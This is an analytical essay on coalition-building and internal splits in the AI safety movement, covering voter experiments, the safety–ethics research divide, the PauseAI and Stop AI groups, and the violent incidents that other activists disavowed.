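The most direct way to test whether an endorser changes support for an AI safety law is to describe the same law to everyone and vary who endorses it. The closest studies did not do this. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a local candidate's party and position on AI, and asked voters whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. This shows how a position affects support for a candidate, but not how the candidate's party affects support for the position.

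In the same survey, Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI by well-known figures without saying who had made them. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 38% agreed with a hopeful statement by Sam Altman about scientific progress. Removing the names was a sensible way to compare the messages, but if the survey had shown the names to half the participants, it could also have measured how much the messengers mattered.

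*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) measured support for a moratorium on AI. The study told some participants that the Republican Party had used AI deceptively in an election, and told others that the Democratic Party had. It did not vary who was said to support the moratorium.

A better experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly attribute support for the same law to Trump, a leading Democrat, Anthropic, a PauseAI protester or nobody, and then ask participants separately about the law, the endorser and the risk. A disliked endorser might reduce only support for the law, or might also reduce belief in the risk. Without such an experiment, the case that endorsers change what people think about AI safety rests on evidence from other issues, mainly welfare, trade and taxes.

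## Coalitions between groups that share a demand but not a reason

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's opponents had different reasons for wanting it gone, and they didn't have to accept each other's. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted states to keep protecting children online and musicians' voices. Steve Bannon wanted to deny technology companies a favour, and AI safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most powerful models.

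A demand to stop something suits this kind of coalition, since nobody has to draft anything. But members still have to stay quiet about their other aims, share the credit and accept allies who may embarrass them. They also have to turn down offers that would satisfy only their own group, which is often the hardest part. Two days before the vote, Blackburn agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium and made exceptions for child safety and artists. It addressed much of her objection but little of the safety groups'. She backed out the next day, and the coalition held.

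### The arithmetic of adding demands

Suppose a campaign with one demand adds five more, each acceptable to 80% of its supporters. If supporters leave when they reject any of the new demands, and rejecting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to reject another, the campaign keeps 0.8⁵ of its supporters, or about 33%. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption about the five added demands | Original supporters left | Size of the campaign |
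|---|---|---|
| People judge each demand independently | 328 | 328 |
| The same 200 people object every time | 800 | 800 |
| Half the supporters accept each demand with a 95% chance, the other half with a 65% chance | 445 | 445 |
| Each demand offends a different fifth of supporters | 0 | 0 |
| People judge independently, but each demand also attracts 300 newcomers | 328 | 1,336 |

A campaign whose supporters all belong to one party is probably close to the second row, because people who support one left-wing demand tend to support others. A campaign that spans both parties is more likely to end up in the fourth row, because it loses conservatives if it adds a tax on automation and the left if it adds limits on immigration.

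The last row shows why leaders add demands anyway. A new demand increases membership if it attracts more people than it drives away, which here means more than a fifth of the current members. The public computing cluster in SB 1047 was meant to do this. But although the campaign in the table grows by a third, to 1,336 members, only about a quarter of them are original supporters. If members vote on strategy, the newcomers could drop the campaign's original demand.

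The model overstates the losses in one respect, because people often tolerate a demand they dislike. It also gives everyone equal weight, although losing its ten best organisers may hurt a campaign more than losing a hundred names from a mailing list.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The oldest argument about alliances in this field is between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased hiring tools and surveillance.

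Many people in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as an argument about scarce resources, in which money, talent and attention that go to an unlikely catastrophe can't go to present victims, who must wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. Some safety advocates have made the charge easy to believe. When Max Tegmark was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro, 2026, *Whose Safety?*).

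Others object to the name as well as the priorities. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, agrees that AI should be safe and praises people who work on privacy and bias. But he urges anyone concerned with real-world harms to resist "AI safety" as a political banner. He fears it will produce a bureaucracy of technical tests that never questions how companies take people's data.

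The usual reply is that both groups face the same opponents. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the AI companies' power is the source of whichever harm one worries about, and that only a coalition can match that power. Having the same opponents is a good reason to look for a common demand, but the groups still have to find one. An audit for racial bias won't stop a superintelligence, and a pause in training larger models would leave today's biased hiring tools in use.

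Another reply is that the charge is partly a factual claim that the evidence doesn't clearly support. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about bias or misinformation. But this is evidence about the public's attention, and the charge is also about funders and governments, whose budgets are more obviously limited.

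By Silva and Oduro's own figures, ethics research has grown even as safety research has overtaken it. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, passing ethics in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 a year to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. But their share fell to 4.2% at the conferences on machine learning and language, which publish most of the research, so ethics researchers have some reason to feel outnumbered.

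AI ethics and AI safety papers cover different subjects. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Part of the gap arises because they didn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. It is harder to explain why only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. Several studies had shown that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. This is a failure of a safety measure, but the researchers presented and published the work as ethics.

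Most safety research is not about extinction. Silva and Oduro counted 28 safety papers, 1.3% of the total, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Most of the rest try to interpret models, attack them or train them to behave.

#### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps along a chain of co-authors, compared with the 21.5% they would have expected if they had assigned the labels at random.

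The gap between the two fields is real but not huge. Roytburg and Miller stress that few people connect them, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. With field labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is typical of co-author networks. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

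Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from it. Only 59 papers built on both fields, another 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, and only 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers used a language model to score the papers, and their own scores at first matched the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they had read the model's explanations.

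When the fields meet, it is usually over values. About 31% of both the bridging papers and the hostile papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way to reduce harm, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Researchers in one field ask how to make a system follow human values, while those in the other ask whose values those are. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

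However, a coalition doesn't need joint research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields doubt whether current tests of AI systems measure what they claim to, and that writers on both sides think competition undermines precautions. Outside audits are an obvious common demand. The two groups would have to agree on what the auditors look for, and a law could require auditors to check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

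### Alliances with other critics of AI

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes why some safety campaigners looked for allies well beyond universities in 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but talk of extinction won't.

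The possible allies fear different things, and each might accept a settlement that did nothing to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. The table simplifies their views, since people within each group disagree.

| Ally | Main worry | Demand it could share with safety campaigners | What might satisfy only the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of data centres | Electricity bills, noise, water | Fewer or slower data centres | A site in another county |
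| Parents' groups | Chatbots that harm children | Safety tests before release | Age limits |
| Labour unions | Lost jobs and bargaining power | Slower deployment | Retraining and severance pay |
| Religious conservatives | Machines that displace people and weaken families | No superhuman AI that nobody can control | A ban on AI companions for minors |
| The political left | Billionaires with unaccountable power | Public oversight of developers | Public ownership of the same systems |

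Senator Bernie Sanders shares several of these worries. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. McCoy thinks safety campaigners and the left are describing the same problem, which is that a few investors and executives have enormous power and no guardrails. A lasting moratorium would slow American AI development, so someone who worries mainly about foreign rivals could oppose it.

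Parents have also become prominent. Parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, has made progress by campaigning against AI-generated images of child abuse.

On the religious right, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted the country to develop useful AI quickly, but not to build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They could therefore share MIRI's central demand while rejecting the left's hostility to the industry.

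Some of these alliances would be uncomfortable. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that broader anti-AI groups would overwhelm the safety side with people who badly misunderstand the problem. He gives data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides can't agree on. A safety campaigner who thinks the water figures are exaggerated must either correct an ally in public or keep quiet about a claim they believe is false.

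### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) provides some evidence about which worries move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Having to choose stops them from rating every message highly.

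Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The messages about children did about equally well however Trippenbach and colleagues worded them. Wording mattered much more for mental health, where one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole theme.

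The test ranked messages against each other, so a message about extinction could finish last and still persuade many people. It also didn't measure action, and in Battiston and colleagues' study far fewer people signed a petition about AI than said they would. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people said they cared deeply about jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility, so worry about jobs may not become political as easily as the ranking implies.

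Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to address one problem will help with another. A politician who wants to prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide might require testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper compares this to environmental policy, in which people worried about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies came to share an agenda.

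They admit that the process could stop early. Legislators might limit children's access to chatbots, which would give the parents what they wanted, then consider the problem solved and move on. Safety campaigners can reduce this danger by asking for broader measures in the first law, such as tests that cover both self-harm and the ability to evade human control, though every added test gives someone a reason to oppose the law.

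### Leicht's case against a broad movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates should not build a mass movement because the subject is a bad fit for one. Movements hold on to their demands, and members treat a change as betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed in 2023 to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand two years later.

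Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leaders of an AI safety movement who wanted to change course would struggle to show members why, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement that worked. It united people with very different complaints around one demand, but couldn't transfer them to another cause after it won.

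He also thinks organising can damage support that already exists. Senators took opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If safety funders had paid to organise the callers, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed them as a front, and might then have dismissed other voters too. A politician who hears from 5,000 people cares more about the larger number who may silently agree than about those 5,000 votes, and paid organising makes the messages weaker evidence of that wider support.

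Leicht's remaining worry is guilt by association. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he doubts the public would see them that way here, because they share funders. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation but still had to account for the actions of someone it didn't know.

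Leicht prefers many narrow organisations. In an earlier essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he imagines some groups making a Christian conservative argument about preserving creation and others attacking corporate power from the left. One could work with unions while another advised security officials who distrust unions. Some would only do research and others would only campaign, so that a scientist's summary of the evidence wouldn't look like lobbying. If one group backed the wrong politician or lost a fight, the others could point to their public disagreements with it. He thinks that because outsiders saw safety groups as a single bloc, nearly all of them suffered when SB 1047 failed.

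This plan avoids the problem of accumulating demands, because each group asks its own supporters for only one or two things. Its weakness, which Leicht partly concedes, is that a few donors fund much of the field, and a dozen seemingly unrelated groups with the same donor look more like a front than a single movement that openly stated its aim would. He insists that the differences between groups must be real, and he expects that groups with distinct politics could find new donors. Until they do, the plan is open to his own objection about manufactured support.

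### PauseAI's case for an organised public

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that experts can tell legislators about the danger, but no group of voters rewards legislators for acting on it. At a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament told the organisers that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. One conversation is weak evidence, but while the AI policy surveys show that the public wants rules, there is little sign that candidates fear losing votes over them.

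PauseAI says it has built a presence in more than 15 countries, with thousands of supporters and volunteers, on about $600,000 since 2023. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, accepts anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reason, much as the Leave campaign did. Organising director Felix de Simone told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the job is to turn that popularity into action.

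PauseAI also thinks the work has to begin early. *Explaining the Joke*, a post from April 2025, argues that governments often act only after a crisis and then choose from ideas already in circulation. It compares PauseAI's work to carving a riverbed before a flood. An organisation that starts recruiting after the first disaster may not have time to train anyone.

Leicht and PauseAI disagree partly about what AI safety lacks. Leicht thinks it already has public sympathy and expert credibility, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. PauseAI thinks sympathy achieves little until voters organise. Leicht cites the defeat of the moratorium as proof that unorganised support works, but an organiser could point out that Bannon has a large audience and knows how to direct it. McCoy adds that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the groups that turn up will shape it.

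Neither side has much direct evidence. Nobody has compared similar places with and without an AI safety movement, and the protests so far have been too small to show what a large one would do.

### Who directs the support once it exists

A coalition that gathers political support may lose control of that support. Leicht fears that more popular causes, such as general anger at technology companies or worries about discrimination and the environment, would take over a safety movement because they are easier to campaign on than a technical argument about controlling AI. The last row of the arithmetic shows how this could happen without anyone planning it, as newcomers gradually outnumber the founders.

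AI companies could also redirect a safety campaign to serve their own interests. Suppose the campaign wins a treaty against dangerous AI research, and the treaty creates a panel to decide which research is dangerous. The leading developers get seats because they have most of the expertise. They then classify their own work as safety research and forbid everybody else's. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways, is a partial precedent. Some historians argue that the railways came to use it to limit competition among themselves.

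A cartel of three might still be better than no treaty if the main danger is a race between many developers. But if the danger comes mainly from what the leading companies are building, the treaty would remove their competitors and let the dangerous work continue with government approval. A later campaign would then face stronger companies.

Organisers can make such a takeover easier to notice by making their demand specific. A demand such as "regulate AI" fits almost any bill, so supporters can't tell when somebody has changed it. A demand that no company may train a model above a stated size, with no exception for safety research, is much harder to change quietly. But Leicht expects this kind of precise demand to go out of date. A campaign could keep its purpose fixed and set its technical limits for a year at a time, though members would have to trust whoever revised the limits.

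### When allies mean different things by one word

People can also join forces without noticing that they disagree. In a 2023 post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch reported asking about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and getting more than a dozen different answers, including introspection, pleasure and pain, and being awake. Most of these people valued whatever they had in mind, so they could agree that consciousness matters, and each gained from the apparent support of the rest. Critch called this a *conflationary alliance*, one that depends on its members conflating several ideas under one word. Such an alliance tends to resist a clear definition, because a definition would show some members that the others never agreed with them.

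Members of an incompletely theorised agreement know exactly which action they support and may know that their reasons differ, whereas in a conflationary alliance the action itself is unclear. The term "AI safety" could easily unite such an alliance. A parent may take it to mean a chatbot that won't encourage self-harm, a security official one that won't help make a weapon, and Soares a machine that doesn't kill everyone. All three would welcome a politician's promise to support AI safety, but at least two might feel misled when they saw the resulting bill.

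The word "alignment" causes similar confusion in research. Roytburg and Miller write that safety and ethics researchers both warn of too little investment in alignment but disagree about what it is. Chen at least avoids this confusion by refusing to campaign under the "safety" label.

Ambiguous words aren't always harmful. People with very different concerns used the term "the environment" and still won separate laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species, because each group eventually named what it wanted. An AI coalition can test its support by replacing the shared word with a description of what the law would require, then seeing who still supports it. The organisers will probably lose some supporters, but they would have lost them anyway when the bill appeared.

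### When the allies are competitors

Competing companies have an additional problem, because an agreement between them may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an unlawful agreement among competitors.

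American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay better products could violate this law even if the motive was safety. Plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that alleging similar behavior isn't enough, since each company may have decided separately. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even when the policy they want would reduce competition.

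These rules affect which demands AI companies can safely share. Executives who back a letter asking Washington to develop tools for pacing AI are fairly safe, as is a company that delays its own training run for its own reasons. Executives who privately promised each other to delay would face much more risk, although that might be the quickest way to slow down. The risk of a public offer to stop if the others stop is somewhere in between.

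Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, whereas Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations regulators consider acceptable, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

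The lawsuit was eleven weeks old on 5 December 2026, and courts usually need longer than that to decide whether an antitrust case may go ahead. The agreement is so far only alleged. Even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious about what their executives say together, which would leave more of the coordination to governments.

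## Splits inside the AI safety movement and how groups handle them

AI safety campaigners and researchers have fallen out over what to demand, how openly to demand it and which tactics to use. Antitrust law limits what rival AI companies can promise each other, but campaigners and researchers are free to agree on whatever they like.

In October 2025 Max Tegmark argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the field had split into two camps. He said Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want to race at all, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants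 binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts approve them.

Tegmark thought that most politicians had never heard of this distinction. People kept asking him whether he was a "boomer or a doomer", as if one could only be for AI or against it. Members of both safety camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He hoped that the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, would show the difference between them.

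### Two camps, or more than two

Some readers were relieved by the post. One commenter said it dissolved a conflationary alliance, in which people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it had shared a name despite having opposite goals. The commenter argued that if one of those courses would kill everybody, somebody has to say so plainly, even if it causes a fight.

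Raemon agreed that the disagreement was real but disliked the title, which reads as a call to choose a side. Raemon worried that naming the groups would entrench them and leave less room for views in between. Another commenter thought many people in Camp A held fairly nuanced opinions, which could harden into a group identity if somebody attacked them as a group. In this commenter's view, the cautious side has strong arguments but few people, so it does better in a discussion than in a fight. The commenter gave the example of climate change in the United States, where public doubt grew even as the evidence mounted.

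A third person replied that most countries never divided over climate change in that way, and that a movement with international aims shouldn't plan around American politics. The criticism of the example is fair, but it doesn't show that AI would avoid the same division in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Raemon's distinction between describing a disagreement and recruiting for a side seems right to me to be the useful one here.

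Tegmark could have written that people who fear AI disagree about whether to race to build it, and asked what follows from that, without asking anyone to join a camp. But he also wanted signatures and public attention, which a careful account of a range of opinion rarely attracts.

Many people fit neither camp, because whether anyone can stop the race is a separate question from whether anyone can build superintelligence safely while it continues. People in Camp A answer "no" to the first question and "perhaps" to the second, and people in Camp B answer the reverse. One commenter answered "no" to both, called this camp D for "doomer", and helped with either approach in case they were wrong. Others were unsure about both and wanted to fund both kinds of work.

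A commenter called TsviBT dismissed this undecided group as "fake". He thought of camps as networks that direct money, jobs and reputation, and he believed that almost nobody with that kind of power really backed both approaches. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for technical research as well as for public education and work that might lead to international agreements. Several people in the discussion plainly held the mixed view, so it exists as a set of beliefs, but nobody added up budgets to find out whether the people who hold it also control money.

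A member of PauseAI described how the division hurts people. The member had ended up in Camp B but could imagine judging the trade-offs differently and working at Anthropic, and wanted to cooperate with people who had done so.

The split became even less clear when Dario Amodei and Boaz Barak, who hadn't signed the 2025 statement, signed the July 2026 letter. Tegmark could answer that a company is still racing if it asks for ways to slow down while speeding up its own work. But refusing to sign in 2025 did not reliably indicate whether someone would support preparations for slowing down.

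### Should advocates ask for what they really want?

An older dispute concerns people who privately favour a halt but publicly ask for less. In a 2023 post, Leahy and Gabe, who advocate stopping the development of human-level AI, described the reasoning they kept hearing. By their account, these people think a halt would be best but is infeasible, and that asking for one would make them seem extreme and weaken the case for feasible measures. They therefore stay quiet about the halt, while taking care never to state an outright falsehood.

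Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably gives other people false beliefs. They also think it fails as a strategy. When they argued for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to adopt stricter precautions as its models become more capable. Some safety researchers praised these policies in public much more loudly than they voiced their private wish for a halt, which let Amodei present a moratorium as the extreme option.

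Support for a halt can look smaller than it is even if nobody lies. If 60 of 100 experts privately want a halt but 50 of those 60 ask only for audits, a legislator hears ten experts calling for a halt and concludes that it is a fringe idea.

Nobody knows how many such experts there were. Leahy and Gabe relied on their own conversations and didn't count them. One commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams actually believed development should stop, and warned that the proposed norm would lead people to accuse those who honestly disagreed of dishonesty.

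The most popular reply defended asking for less than you want. It argued that someone who thinks the minimum wage should be $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that this is not dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference elsewhere. A commenter who works in animal advocacy added that other social movements would have achieved little if they had refused to compromise.

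The reply covers what a person campaigns for, but not how they answer a direct question. Another commenter recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023, at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. When pressed again, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world", which is much vaguer than extinction.

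At a reasonable minimum, advocates may ask for the lesser measure but should name the greater one if questioned. Leahy and Gabe want people to volunteer it, which would correct the legislator's mistaken count but could also end some meetings early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their demand openly. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page published under the name of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international treaty banning superintelligence and says the warning in the book's title is not hyperbole. A commenter on Tegmark's post who leaned towards Camp A complained that Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out how such a treaty would come about. The commenter would have taken the plan more seriously if it had resembled a limited agreement such as New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons.

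### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

The sharpest split among the activist groups has been over breaking the law. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023, and Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they launched Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience and she wouldn't allow it.

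| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A global halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control | A pause on developing human-level AI | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI |
| Tactics | Legal protests, petitions, lobbying, public education | Legal protests, meetings with members of Congress | Protests, sit-ins, blocking company entrances |
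| Leadership | International federation with national groups | Elmore, founder and executive director | Five co-leaders in April 2026, after both founders had gone |
| Rules | Protesters promise nonviolence and obedience to the law | Volunteers sign an agreement with the same two promises | Nonviolence, but members may break the law |

The difference in demands currently matters less than the difference in tactics. Several people replying to Tegmark pointed out that "not until it is safe" and "never" both mean a moratorium for now, and would differ only once someone could credibly claim to have made superintelligence safe. One of them wrote that, as PauseAI saw it, the two groups were "currently on exactly the same team". A month later, PauseAI US said publicly that it didn't work with Stop AI at all.

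Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruption. An organiser explained the reasoning in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), before a sit-in at the company's gate that October. The group claimed in a press release that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser hoped, more modestly, that a small group could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, after which many other communities would have to act.

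Police arrested protesters for locking OpenAI's front doors in February 2025. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail over a door-locking protest there, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

PauseAI US has worked to look different. Its organisers check protest signs and turn away any that a passer-by might read as violent, including signs with pictures of blood. One volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. Transformer reported that Elmore has said the group's protests are often tiny because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

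Others find such protests too easy to ignore. A short PauseAI demonstration had frustrated Michael Trazzi before he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company by coming back every day and "actually being annoying". On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) writes that few AI safety advocates will consider drastic measures, despite how urgent they say the danger is.

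Someone who expects a catastrophe soon can reject drastic tactics without being a hypocrite. They have a reason to choose whatever tactic is most likely to prevent the catastrophe, and a drastic one that turns the public away would be a bad choice however urgent the problem.

### Threats, an attack and the disavowals

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors after hearing that a man linked to Stop AI might want to hurt them. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that security staff also told employees to take off their badges before leaving and to avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo.

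Stop AI said that its co-founder, Kirchner, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group blocked his access to the funds, expelled him and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. When members found his home unlocked and empty, they also alerted the AI companies. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

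In its public statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms". The group also told him that he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, and ended by promising that it would win. One reader thought this defiant ending was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and stressed that it was separate from Stop AI, whose founders had left PauseAI US because it wouldn't let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. It also disclosed that it had once organised a protest with Kirchner, in February 2024, when he campaigned under the name No AGI. The disclosure was sensible because a reporter could easily have found the connection and made the claim of separation look false.

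The attack on Altman's home came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He is also accused of then going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to break the glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down.

Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, where he wrote in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role in the group and attended no events. Moderators once warned him over an ambiguous message, and they banned him after the attack. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

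Stop AI was less thorough at first. In a statement that Common Dreams quoted on the day of the attack, the group said that, as far as it knew, nobody ever associated with it was involved. Four days later it reported that Moreno-Gama had joined its public online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Joining a forum is a weak association, but the later report still made the first statement look careless.

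The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned the attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

These disavowals got the facts about membership into the news coverage, but they did not satisfy critics of the groups' rhetoric. Showing that a suspect was never a member doesn't show that a group's warnings had no effect on him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt had published a similar argument after the November threat.

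Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against lumping together people who want regulation and people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the first group can create the resentment that drives the second. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

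Neither theory has been tested, and two cases aren't enough to decide between them. If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama attacked even after receiving a warning in one group's forum and a firm refusal in the other's. But nobody can count the people whom a peaceful group talked out of something worse. Weiss-Blatt's argument also applies to more than activists, since Altman himself signed the 2023 extinction statement. The possibility that a warning might disturb someone is a reason to word it carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

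Stop AI's most useful act was probably calling the police and the companies, which, unlike a press statement, could have protected people. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with Congress, and had to spend part of the trip answering questions about a man she had never worked with.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the influence that a movement's more extreme members have on how people treat its moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

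*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the other group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

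In these experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda did not. The moderates seemed less radical next to people who destroyed property, so participants identified with them and supported them more. However, experiments of this size can detect quite small differences, and these measured opinions just after people had read a short description.

The result seems to conflict with the 2020 experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, in which extreme tactics reduced support for a movement and usually for its cause. Both findings can be true, because a person may think less of animal rights after reading about vandalism and still prefer the group that didn't do it.

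Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more.

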